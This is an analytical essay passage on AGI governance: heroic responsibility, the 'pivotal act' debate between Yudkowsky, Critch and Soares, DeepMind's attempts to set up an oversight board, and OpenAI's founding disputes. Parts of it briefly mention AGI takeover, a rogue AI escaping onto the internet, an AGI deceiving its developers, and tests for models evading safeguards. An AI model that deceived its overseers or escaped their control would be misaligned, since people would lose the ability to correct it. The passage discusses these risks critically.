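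Heroic responsibility is different from the wish for a decisive role. Someone who feels answerable for an outcome should be relieved when another person brings it about. But such a person finds it hard to hand a problem over, because telling whoever is in charge never ends the duty. Heroic responsibility also gives anyone who does want the role a noble way to describe what they are doing. The forum post *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* observes that a James Bond villain has it too, since he picks an audacious goal and pursues it with great determination, whatever society thinks.

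Wei Dai later argued that people should stop spreading the idea of heroic responsibility. Several labs were racing to build superintelligence and forcing the consequences on humanity without its consent, and each could tell itself that it was saving the world. Dai thought that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea reached without reading Yudkowsky, was contributing to this. He wrote that the idea might make sense if everyone could overcome their biases. Since people mostly can't, societies protect themselves with informed consent, boards and the separation of powers. A person who believes that following the rules is no excuse for failure has a reason to bypass these safeguards, and those who praise such a person find it harder to object when somebody else breaks the rules.

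Heroic responsibility pulls people the opposite way from the principle of conformity, the proposed remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

One reply argued that Dai had blamed the wrong motive, because most of the powerful people in AI want power and influence and are not taking responsibility for the world at all. The person replying thought this was especially true of Altman, and that Elon Musk had historically been closer to putting responsibility first, but described these impressions as weak. The reply also suggested that people moved by responsibility will often turn down money and prestige, and will stay with a problem long after most others would have given up. People who want power, it said, change causes when the fashion changes, because they are attached to the reward for solving a problem rather than to the problem.

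Others defended heroic responsibility by saying that, in Yudkowsky's fiction, it never permits a person to abandon ethical limits or reason dishonestly, so a founder who joins a reckless race has misunderstood it. Dai was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky himself had originally proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe, and if he could misapply his own idea, others would too.

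Neither side had much evidence about what had motivated the founders. The attitude is older than the phrase, since Szilard was planning to save mankind in 1932. Even if the reply is right about the founders, it does not resolve Dai's worry, because people who seek power can still use heroic responsibility to justify themselves.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" now most often means a single act that would end the danger from all other AGI projects. People usually imagine someone doing it with the first safe AGI. Yudkowsky's original definition, on Arbital's *Pivotal act* page, is broader and covers any action "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called the term "guarded" because he expected researchers to stretch it to cover whatever they were working on.

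He therefore gave examples of what did not qualify. Curing cancer would be wonderful but would not change the danger from AI, and neither would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He also compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

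Some of his examples of possible pivotal acts involve no force, such as making people much more intelligent or running copies of human researchers on fast computers to give them centuries to think. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies was a borderline case.

The meaning has since drifted several times. At first "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, which left researchers without a word for the good events alone. By late 2021 they used it for events that "upset the current gameboard" in humanity's favour. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* reports hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, five years after Yudkowsky wrote it up, and complains that they were applying it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. Meanwhile, critics and some supporters narrowed it to a lab forcibly shutting down its rivals.

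A commenter on that post wanted to drop the term because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions". He argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, and that a heroic rescue adds little by comparison. A defender replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of heroic rescues in the past is a poor guide to it. That may be so, but the commenter is still right that the term affects what people look for. Someone who searches only for single acts large enough to save the world will overlook combinations of smaller ones, and will probably find that search more exciting than looking for combinations.

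### Yudkowsky's argument

In September 2021 Yudkowsky explained to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, why he thought somebody would have to perform a pivotal act. At the start of the transcript of their conversation, Yudkowsky asks that nobody summarise any part of it as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. His reasoning about the need for a pivotal act had four steps.

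1. AGI can kill everyone. Once developers can make an AGI far more intelligent than people, anyone who does so without having learned to control it will destroy the world.
2. Several groups will soon be able to build it. In the best case, Yudkowsky expected a period of between three months and two years in which only a few groups would have AGI and could all choose to hold back. After that, too many would have it.
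3. No act available without AGI would stop them. If people could prevent the disaster by ordinary means they could do it today, and he knew of no such means.
4. The first group or groups to build AGI must therefore use it to do something that prevents everyone else from destroying the world.

The argument also depends on the first group being able to direct its AGI well enough to carry out this one task, even if it couldn't safely trust the AGI with anything else. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the least dangerous task that would be enough. Ngo suggested asking the AGI to work on the safety problem. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than many alternatives, because the AGI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

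He added that people would consider any sufficient act politically unacceptable. His example of how drastic it would have to be was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI depends on. He said he did not plan to do this and had in mind something easier to control, which he did not describe. The proposal for a single dominant firm that Altman described to his staff in 2026 closely resembles this example.

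Yudkowsky did not say that MIRI had to be the group that acted. His colleague Bensinger distinguished what MIRI wanted some group to do from MIRI's own strategy, and wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop". This separates the argument from any wish by Yudkowsky to take the role himself. Other people may still be tempted, because anyone who runs a leading lab can read the fourth step and conclude that they have a duty to win.

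### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, published two forum posts in 2022 arguing against such plans. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that a later project would probably do so if the world let every project continue. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab to build AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. He was relieved that the leading labs did not seem to share that view.

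He argued that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A lab that plans to overpower others will not trust them, and they will have little reason to work with it. As the staff grows, the feeling of "us against the world" becomes harder to keep up. New employees have ordinary doubts, which make colleagues suspect that they will betray the plan, and so the team quarrels. If the lab does obtain a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or close the lab down, and that pressure is likely to make them act rashly.

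Rival labs would also find out, if only because employees change jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property, and even their physical safety if an attack on their equipment went wrong. Each would also want to be first, so as to keep some control over the future and apply its own ideas about safety, and would take more risks to get there. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the second of the two posts, adds that the lab planning the act could also be at risk from its own staff, because someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good may one day decide that the greater good requires violating their employer's.

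He also thought it was a mistake to conclude from "someone must stop the other projects" that "the first AGI team must stop them with its AGI". Before a company reaches AGI, he argued, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who have no stake in the company and did not believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to make every judgment and do all the work itself.

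Finally, Critch thought it mattered who held the power to stop other people's AI. He was open to humanity developing ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to plan this. The AGI they relied on might be deceiving them, and intruding on other people's property is risky enough without that uncertainty.

Critch proposed replacing the pivotal act with a "pivotal process", in which many institutions bring about the same large change together. His example was a far more secure internet, with devices in many places that could shut down any hardware running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it. He argued that attempting the process was safer, because the world would change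 piece by piece, and easier, because it would not constantly alarm everyone else. He did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination required.

### Replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had talked about destroying all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". The reply is effective against Critch's example, which would require a good deal of coercion. It is less effective against his main point, because people regard coercion differently when elected governments have debated it and courts can review it than when a company's employees have decided on it in private.

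Other critics thought that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. They said the people he was criticising knew that the United Nations could act but doubted that anyone could persuade it to, and that telling them humanity should do something is not a plan. Many of those people thought a pivotal act was unlikely to succeed, but that regulation was even less likely to. Another reply was that even someone who thinks a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary should not make the idea shameful, in case it is the only thing that works.

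Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, answered the moral worry most directly. People often asked him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He wrote that he would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but none existed, and he thought a committee would do the job badly. In his view, the duty therefore fell to whoever happened to be in a position to prevent the catastrophe.

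Soares agreed that the moral hazard was enormous and that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He proposed that the group stop people from destroying the world with AGI, then hand every lasting decision to some process that allowed for moral progress, while trying not to shape the future itself. He pointed out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that there is no reason to think people today have finished learning. He reported that researchers in his circle often said it shouldn't matter who does the job, as long as they do it correctly.

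This is what a person who wanted only the result would say, but the separation is harder to make than Soares suggests. To keep the world safe for even ten years, the group would have to decide who may build AI and what to do about those who disobey, and these decisions would shape whatever comes later. Nobody outside the group could make it hand over power on the agreed day. Soares thought that people competent enough to solve the safety problem would also tend to give up power. His evidence was his colleagues' attitudes, but none of them had held power of that kind.

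### Which premise carries the dispute

Critch and Yudkowsky both think that AGI can kill everyone and that several groups will be able to build it. They disagree about whether anything short of the first lab's AGI could stop those groups, and the answer depends largely on whether institutions will listen. People already disagreed about that in 2013. In MIRI's (2014) summary of that year's meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei think it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thinks it is hard.

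Yudkowsky and Amodei had even argued about Szilard. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would still take seriously a letter like the one Szilard had Einstein sign in 1939. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had, more or less, written to President Obama and got $100 million. Yudkowsky thought that governments could roughly understand the danger from biotechnology but could not understand AI.

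Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this one judgment. Let q be humanity's chance of survival if no lab plans a pivotal act. Suppose that one lab does plan one. It has a chance *a* of getting AGI first, and if it does, its act succeeds with probability p. If the act fails, everyone dies. If the lab is not first, humanity's chance is still a little worse than it would have been, by an amount c, because of the distrust and racing that Critch describes. The plan improves the odds only if

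*a*p + (1 − *a*)(q − c) > q

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of being first and a 50% chance of succeeding if it is. For someone who gives the world's institutions a 30% chance, and who thinks the plan would lower that chance by 5 percentage points, the chance of survival falls from 30% to 27.5%. Planning the act is then a mistake, even though a lab that got there first would be more likely to succeed than the institutions are. For someone who gives the institutions a 1% chance, the chance of survival rises to at least 5%, even if the plan reduces the institutions' chance to zero. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why Critch's points about distrust and racing made little impression on the most pessimistic people, who could accept that the plan would do this harm because they thought the institutions had almost no chance anyway.

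A wish for the decisive role could bias an estimate of q without anyone noticing. Nobody can measure q, and a person who wants to be the one who saves the world has a reason to find governments hopeless. Pessimism about institutions doesn't prove such a wish, since many people who want no part in AI are just as pessimistic. But a lab leader who reasons this way should probably ask someone who doesn't run a lab to estimate q.

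The calculation also depends on p, so extreme pessimism about the technical problem counts against the pivotal act too. If the safety problem is so difficult that everyone else will fail at it, the first lab will probably fail as well. Suppose the lab's chance of success is 5% rather than 50%, and planning the act still eliminates the 1% chance of survival without it. The overall chance of survival then falls from 1% to 0.5%.

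### The turn to an international halt

This is close to where MIRI's leaders ended up. Yudkowsky had told Ngo in 2021 that making AGI safe was "really actually quite extremely difficult", and Soares wrote that by far the most likely outcome was that people would fail at it and destroy themselves. From 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called on governments to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and in 2024 the institute made an international agreement to do this its main goal. In September 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, and that governments must agree to prevent it.

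The "anyone" in the title includes the authors and their friends. The book completely rejects "better me than them", since on its view a careful group's AI is as deadly as a careless group's. Its online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, criticises AI researchers who say that they must build superintelligence before China does. It argues that someone who truly expected both outcomes to be horrible would at least raise the possibility of a treaty.

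In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had dismissed a treaty as hard to enforce, and enforcing one has not become easy since. But their estimate of the alternative had changed, and audiences had become more receptive. According to the supplement, people who spoke seriously about extinction from AI in 2015 got puzzled looks, but after ChatGPT the subject became mainstream, at least among people who work in technology. That gives some support to Critch, who had expected demonstrations of surprising abilities to win over outsiders. It doesn't show that governments will agree to stop, which is much harder to achieve than getting their attention.

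It is hard to tell whether the turn shows that MIRI's leaders wanted the result rather than the role. A halt would take the decisive role away from everyone, including them, and they would leave enforcement to governments. They also did not invent a new condition when serious rivals appeared. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that another project would be acceptable if it showed far more concern than existing ones did, and he and Soares fault today's labs for much the same lack of concern.

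By 2023, however, the institute had little chance of a decisive role to give up, because companies with billions of dollars were far ahead of it. Someone who has already lost the race has little to lose by asking for a halt, which would also stop those who were winning. And a person can want to be the one who warned the world in time, which is another kind of decisive role.

What Yudkowsky and Soares did earlier is better evidence. In 2011 the institute already had support from Peter Thiel, a wealthy investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in the following years several people who shared its fears raised very large sums to start labs. Yudkowsky and Soares could at least have tried to do the same but did not. This suggests that by then they cared more about the result than about their own role, although it is weak evidence about the young Yudkowsky who signed himself "Navigator"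 in 2000. Yudkowsky does not think any lab has yet met the standard he described in 2013, so nobody knows whether he would accept a safe superintelligence from one of the companies he has criticised.

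## DeepMind: one team to build AGI, and the failed search for a board to watch it

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Demis Hassabis raised the money to build AGI himself. He was a London neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and video game designer. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, hoping to gather the people most capable of building AGI into one careful team. After selling the company to Google in 2014, he and Suleyman spent years asking, without success, for a board that could overrule Google and, up to a point, the two of them. The most detailed account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for it, so the book partly reflects how Hassabis saw these events after the talks had failed.

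### One team, out of sight

When DeepMind began, few people would admit to working on AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes Hassabis on a stage in San Francisco in August 2010, stalling before he said the term. With so few rivals, it was not absurd to think the work might stay within a single project.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, but shared its assumption that AI was most likely to be safe if only one project built it. He imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on finishing superintelligence safely. According to Mallaby, Hassabis occasionally returned to this idea in conversation.

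There is a good argument for having only one team build AGI. A lab without competitors can stop to check its work, and the unilateralist's curse does not arise because only one group's misjudgment can do harm.

But a single team shuts out people who might notice its mistakes. At Los Alamos, seclusion had kept most of the scientists from learning that Germany would have no bomb. The plan also needed every other gifted and ambitious researcher to join a team that Hassabis would convene. He was asking them to care more about the result than about their own role in it, and many did not.

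Hassabis also identified strongly with Ender Wiggin, the hero of Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Ender is a gifted child whom the military trains on a space station to command a war against an alien species. He plays the decisive role in the war without having chosen it, and he wins by destroying the aliens' home planet in what he believes is a training exercise. The adults in charge tell him only afterwards that the battle was real.

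A favourite novel is weak evidence of a motive. Hassabis also saw himself as a pure scientist who hoped to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein had, which doesn't require being in command. The two ambitions can lead to different decisions. When DeepMind ran short of money, Hassabis had to choose between staying independent, which meant constant fundraising, and getting on with the research under an owner.

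### The sale to Google

Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, had stopped investing by late 2012. Elon Musk tried to buy the company, and Facebook offered more for it than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google because it could credibly promise enough computing power and because he disliked raising money. These reasons count against greed as his main motive and suggest that he did not need to own the company that built AGI.

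He did try to keep some control over AGI itself. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. According to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's article, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created". Futurism, citing the same article, reported that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled this board.

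If that is right, Hassabis sold the company but kept the part that would matter most if it succeeded. Someone who wanted the decisive role would want such a clause, but so would someone who distrusted a large advertising company with AGI. The contract had a practical weakness, because its main power applied to AGI, which did not exist yet, while Google already owned the business, paid the staff and supplied the computers.

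### From the SpaceX meeting to the term sheet

DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn. DeepMind's leaders gave up some secrecy to let outsiders hear and criticize their plans. According to Mallaby, Musk used what he had heard to help start a rival lab, OpenAI. Hassabis was furious and felt that his guests had double-crossed him.

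The board failed because of its design, before Google had refused anything. Its members knew enough about AI to judge DeepMind's work, but some were also rich and interested enough to compete with it. Anyone choosing overseers for an AGI lab still faces this problem, because people who understand the technology usually have a stake in it.

It is unclear whether the board did anything else. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that a former DeepMind executive said the ethics board had never existed or met. That is hard to reconcile with the meeting at SpaceX, unless the executive did not think one meeting made it a functioning board.

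DeepMind's leaders next proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, Google's new parent company, and three independents. Decisions would need five votes, so DeepMind's three members could not win without at least two others. This was a real concession compared with a board that their own team controlled. Alphabet would have had to give up more, since it could have lost a vote about a company it owned outright, and it never put such a board in charge.

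Control of the board would have depended on who chose the three independents. If each independent sided with DeepMind in 30% of its disagreements with Alphabet, regardless of how the other two voted, DeepMind would win about 22% of those votes. If each sided with DeepMind 70% of the time, it would win about 78%. By helping to pick three sympathetic outsiders, a founder or Alphabet could therefore have kept most of their power while appearing to share it.

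Even so, such a board could have made one lab much safer. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, where one person alone takes a harmful step about 16% of the time, a majority of nine people who judge independently would take it less than 1% of the time. But the board could not have controlled other labs. If four labs had such boards and a fifth had one person in charge, the chance that at least one lab took the step would still be about 18%.

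Hoffman offered $1 billion to help DeepMind break away from Google. The founders would have given up Google's computing power and its willingness to cover DeepMind's losses, which were about £470 million in 2018. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted less than two years. Google had no reason to release a company it had bought for its talent, so a breakaway might have meant persuading the researchers to resign and start again.

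The founders' response to the offer is useful but ambiguous evidence of what they wanted. Someone who needed sole control might well have taken the money, but they stayed. They may have preferred the science and the resources to independence, or they may have thought that a poorer DeepMind would fall behind and have no say. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise far more than $1 billion, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

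The founders then tried to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company", a name with no legal meaning that was meant to convey that AGI would affect the whole world. Olson reported that they told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 and later sought to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would have continued to fund the work and received an exclusive licence to the technology. In return, it would have accepted limits on how it used the technology, including a ban on using it for weapons or surveillance.

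By giving up shareholders, DeepMind's leaders would have lost the chance to grow rich from the company's rising value and left nearly all the commercial benefit to Alphabet. But Alphabet would have been paying for a laboratory it did not own and could not fully direct.

By 2018 DeepMind and Google had got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that lawyers use to write the contract, but they never completed the final contract. Relations between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been tense since about 2017. Pichai seems to have thought more about the near future than Google's founders did. The founders took AGI more seriously, but by then they were not active enough in the company to decide the outcome. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google, the company merged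 DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

### A seat at the table

In Mallaby's account, both Hassabis and Suleyman came to see the talks as futile. Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept a board. He moved to Google in 2019 and to Microsoft in 2024, where he ran the consumer AI business. Each man decided that he could do more good by using his own influence inside a large company than by trying again to design an institution.

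Hassabis gives two reasons for preferring influence. A board may fail in a crisis, when its members have little time and incomplete information, and principles written early may turn out to be wrong as people learn more about the technology.

OpenAI's board gave him an example of the first problem in November 2023. But a person can fail in a crisis too, and a company can usually move one executive aside more easily than it can abolish a board with legal powers. The argument about principles works against a charter that nobody can amend, but not against a board, because part of a board's job is to revise the rules as facts change. Both reasons also came after Google had said no, and people often find fault with things they could not have, though the faults may still be real.

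Mallaby thinks that having a well-meaning person involved in the decisions offers little reassurance. Events since the talks ended mostly support him. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally. Some of the London staff tried to form a union, but Google declined to recognise it voluntarily.

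The founders had tried to rule out these same uses by contract. If Alphabet had accepted those limits, it could not have signed the Pentagon agreement in that form without breaking or renegotiating them. Hassabis's part in the company's decisions did not bind it in the same way.

Hassabis may not have wanted it to. He and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the February 2025 blog post that announced the change and argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have been defending a decision he had argued against, or he may have changed his mind, which would be consistent with his remark about early principles. Outsiders cannot tell which, though they would have had a better chance with a board that kept minutes and gave reasons.

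The staff who objected at least had colleagues and a public letter. A lone executive who disagrees with the company can argue privately, give way or leave. Giving way looks sensible each time, because a replacement might be worse. This is the "better me than them" argument again, and it rarely includes a point at which the executive should stop giving way.

### Google's interest and the founders' wish

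The wish for a decisive role may have had little to do with why DeepMind never got its board. Google had bought the company and was covering its losses, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to refuse any arrangement that let others decide what it could do with the results. It would probably have refused even if DeepMind's leaders had had no ambition. Competition strengthened that reason. After ChatGPT became popular, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradualism then crumbled.

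This explanation fits the end of the talks well, because Google was the side that withdrew. It does not explain why Hassabis wanted a single team or why he stayed when the talks failed. Money explains little of that either, since he had rejected Facebook's higher offer and later supported a structure without shareholders. Access to computing power explains a good deal more, because a researcher who wanted only to do the best science had reason to stay at Google whether or not anyone supervised the company properly.

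Whether the nine-member board would have reduced the founders' power depends on the starting point. Under the 2014 agreement, their team was supposed to control any AGI, so the board would have left them with less power. But in practice Google owned DeepMind, and compared with that, the board would have given them three votes they did not have. Proposing a board made up entirely of outsiders would have been clearer evidence that they cared more about oversight than about their own part in it. Their willingness to be outvoted is still some evidence, because a person determined to have the final word would hardly spend years designing a body that could take it away.

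### Hassabis's proposal for the last steps

By 2026 Hassabis was asking for a board again, this time for the whole industry. At Stanford in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for "smart regulation" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably only a few years away and that society was not giving itself enough time to get the next step right.

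He proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money. Labs whose models exceeded certain thresholds would at first submit them voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or getting around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if it judged one necessary.

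According to the essay, the board would include independent experts. In an interview about the plan, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority. He had already discussed the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and wanted the board running before the end of the year.

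This improves in several ways on the boards he had sought from Google. It would apply to every leading lab, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless one. The testers would update their evaluations perhaps every three months, which addresses his worry about fixing principles too early. If he still believes that boards fail in a crisis, it is odd that he would give this one the job of slowing down an entire industry, though the American government would back it.

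The plan has a large gap for the last steps to AGI. Tests before release come too late if the danger arises while a lab is training a model or using it internally. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown could apply at that stage, and the essay does not say who could order one or what would happen to a lab that refused. Hassabis writes that questions about values, meaning and the economy after AGI "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but for the technical problem that comes first, he relies mostly on leading experts working under government oversight.

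The proposal is fairly good evidence that he does not insist on making the decision himself, because a majority of outsiders could delay his own company's models. It would be stronger evidence if he had made it while Google was ahead. According to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), Google's models were about six months behind the best on coding at the time, and a slowdown hurts a lagging company less than the leader. Still, long before Google fell behind, he had wanted developers to take more time as they neared AGI.

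Three weeks after the essay, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI" (9to5Google, 2026). Someone who wanted to be in charge when AGI arrived would not normally stop running DeepMind just before he expected that to happen.

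People disagree about how much he gave up. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the change meant little because Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was already running the company day to day. Engineers who spoke to Nolan thought the change was less voluntary. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, and three thought power was passing from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

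Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of DeepMind and reports directly to Pichai. If a Standards Body one day asks Google to slow down, Hassabis can advise Kavukcuoglu and Pichai to agree, but they will decide.

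## OpenAI: founded to prevent one person's control, then divided over who would have it

OpenAI's founders expected someone to build AGI and did not want it to be Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like people at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

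These messages became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit and posts that OpenAI published that year in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in order. The messages are unusually good evidence because the founders were mostly writing to each other rather than to the public. But lawyers and the company chose which ones to release, and one reader of the compilation pointed out that people often discuss power by phone instead of in writing.

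In June Altman sent a fuller plan. He wanted the project to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future. He proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Altman added that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on that board. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The project was meant to spread power, but this plan would have left its hardest questions to five wealthy men.

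Musk agreed to this plan about two months before he attended DeepMind's safety meeting at SpaceX, so he was already planning a rival lab when he came to help oversee DeepMind. This makes Hassabis's anger easier to understand.

### What the founding argument leaves out

In his email, Altman goes straight from saying that someone other than Google should be first to proposing a new project. Like others who argue "better me than them", he ignores the chance that the new lab will lose and that its only effect will be to make everyone hurry.

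Suppose Google's AGI would end in catastrophe with probability g, and a more careful new lab's with a smaller probability n. The new lab has a chance s of getting there first, and the competition adds h to the risk, whoever wins. Founding the lab makes the world safer only if

s(g − n) > h

If g is 30%, n is 10% and s is 20%, the new lab lowers the risk by 4 percentage points before counting the race. A race that adds 5 points makes the venture harmful overall, even though the founders are right that they are more careful than Google. These numbers are invented. But anyone who uses Altman's argument needs estimates of s and h, and his email has neither.

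The founders soon faced some of the competition they had started. On the day they announced OpenAI, in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. They raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and told Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, that they must hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". This competition was over hiring, and nobody skipped a safety test because of it. The harm was clearer after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Hassabis spoke of wartime.

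In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist the founders had recruited from Google, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, Musk's car company, told Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, because Google could copy its advances and use them at scale.

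OpenAI's founders had a second argument, that another lab would help even if it was no safer than Google. In March 2016 Brockman told Musk that he proposed to tell a magazine's fact checker that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He later argued that OpenAI's example could keep the other labs honest, which would make h smaller or even negative. Hassabis believed instead that a single project was safest, yet he and OpenAI's founders all concluded that they should run a project themselves. Either side could be right, but because they reached the same flattering conclusion from opposite premises, each had some reason to check it again.

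### Musk and the fear of a dictatorship

In February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 he was telling his co-founders that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and they agreed.

Musk had some grounds for this, since Hassabis did want a single team. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself before Google bought it, which would have put that team under his own control. He might have given it a better structure than Google did, but his bid suggests that he objected more to who owned the leading lab than to its having one owner.

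At the 2026 trial, Musk gave a reason that had more to do with Google. He said its co-founder Larry Page had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit. If Page said this, Musk had an excellent reason to want someone else in charge of AGI, but it didn't follow that he should be that person.

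### The negotiations of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated that the hardware might cost up to $10 billion, and wrote that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company. Brockman's outline of the path ended with a government project, with question marks for its date. In August, when OpenAI's software beat the best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk called it "the triggering event", and the founders began negotiating over the company.

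OpenAI (2024) reports in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk asked for a majority of the shares, control of the board at the start, and the post of chief executive. According to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk initially wanted 90% of the equity and later softened his demand, but that it "always was a majority". Musk told his co-founders on one call that he didn't care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. That would explain why he wanted the shares, but not why he wanted to be chief executive.

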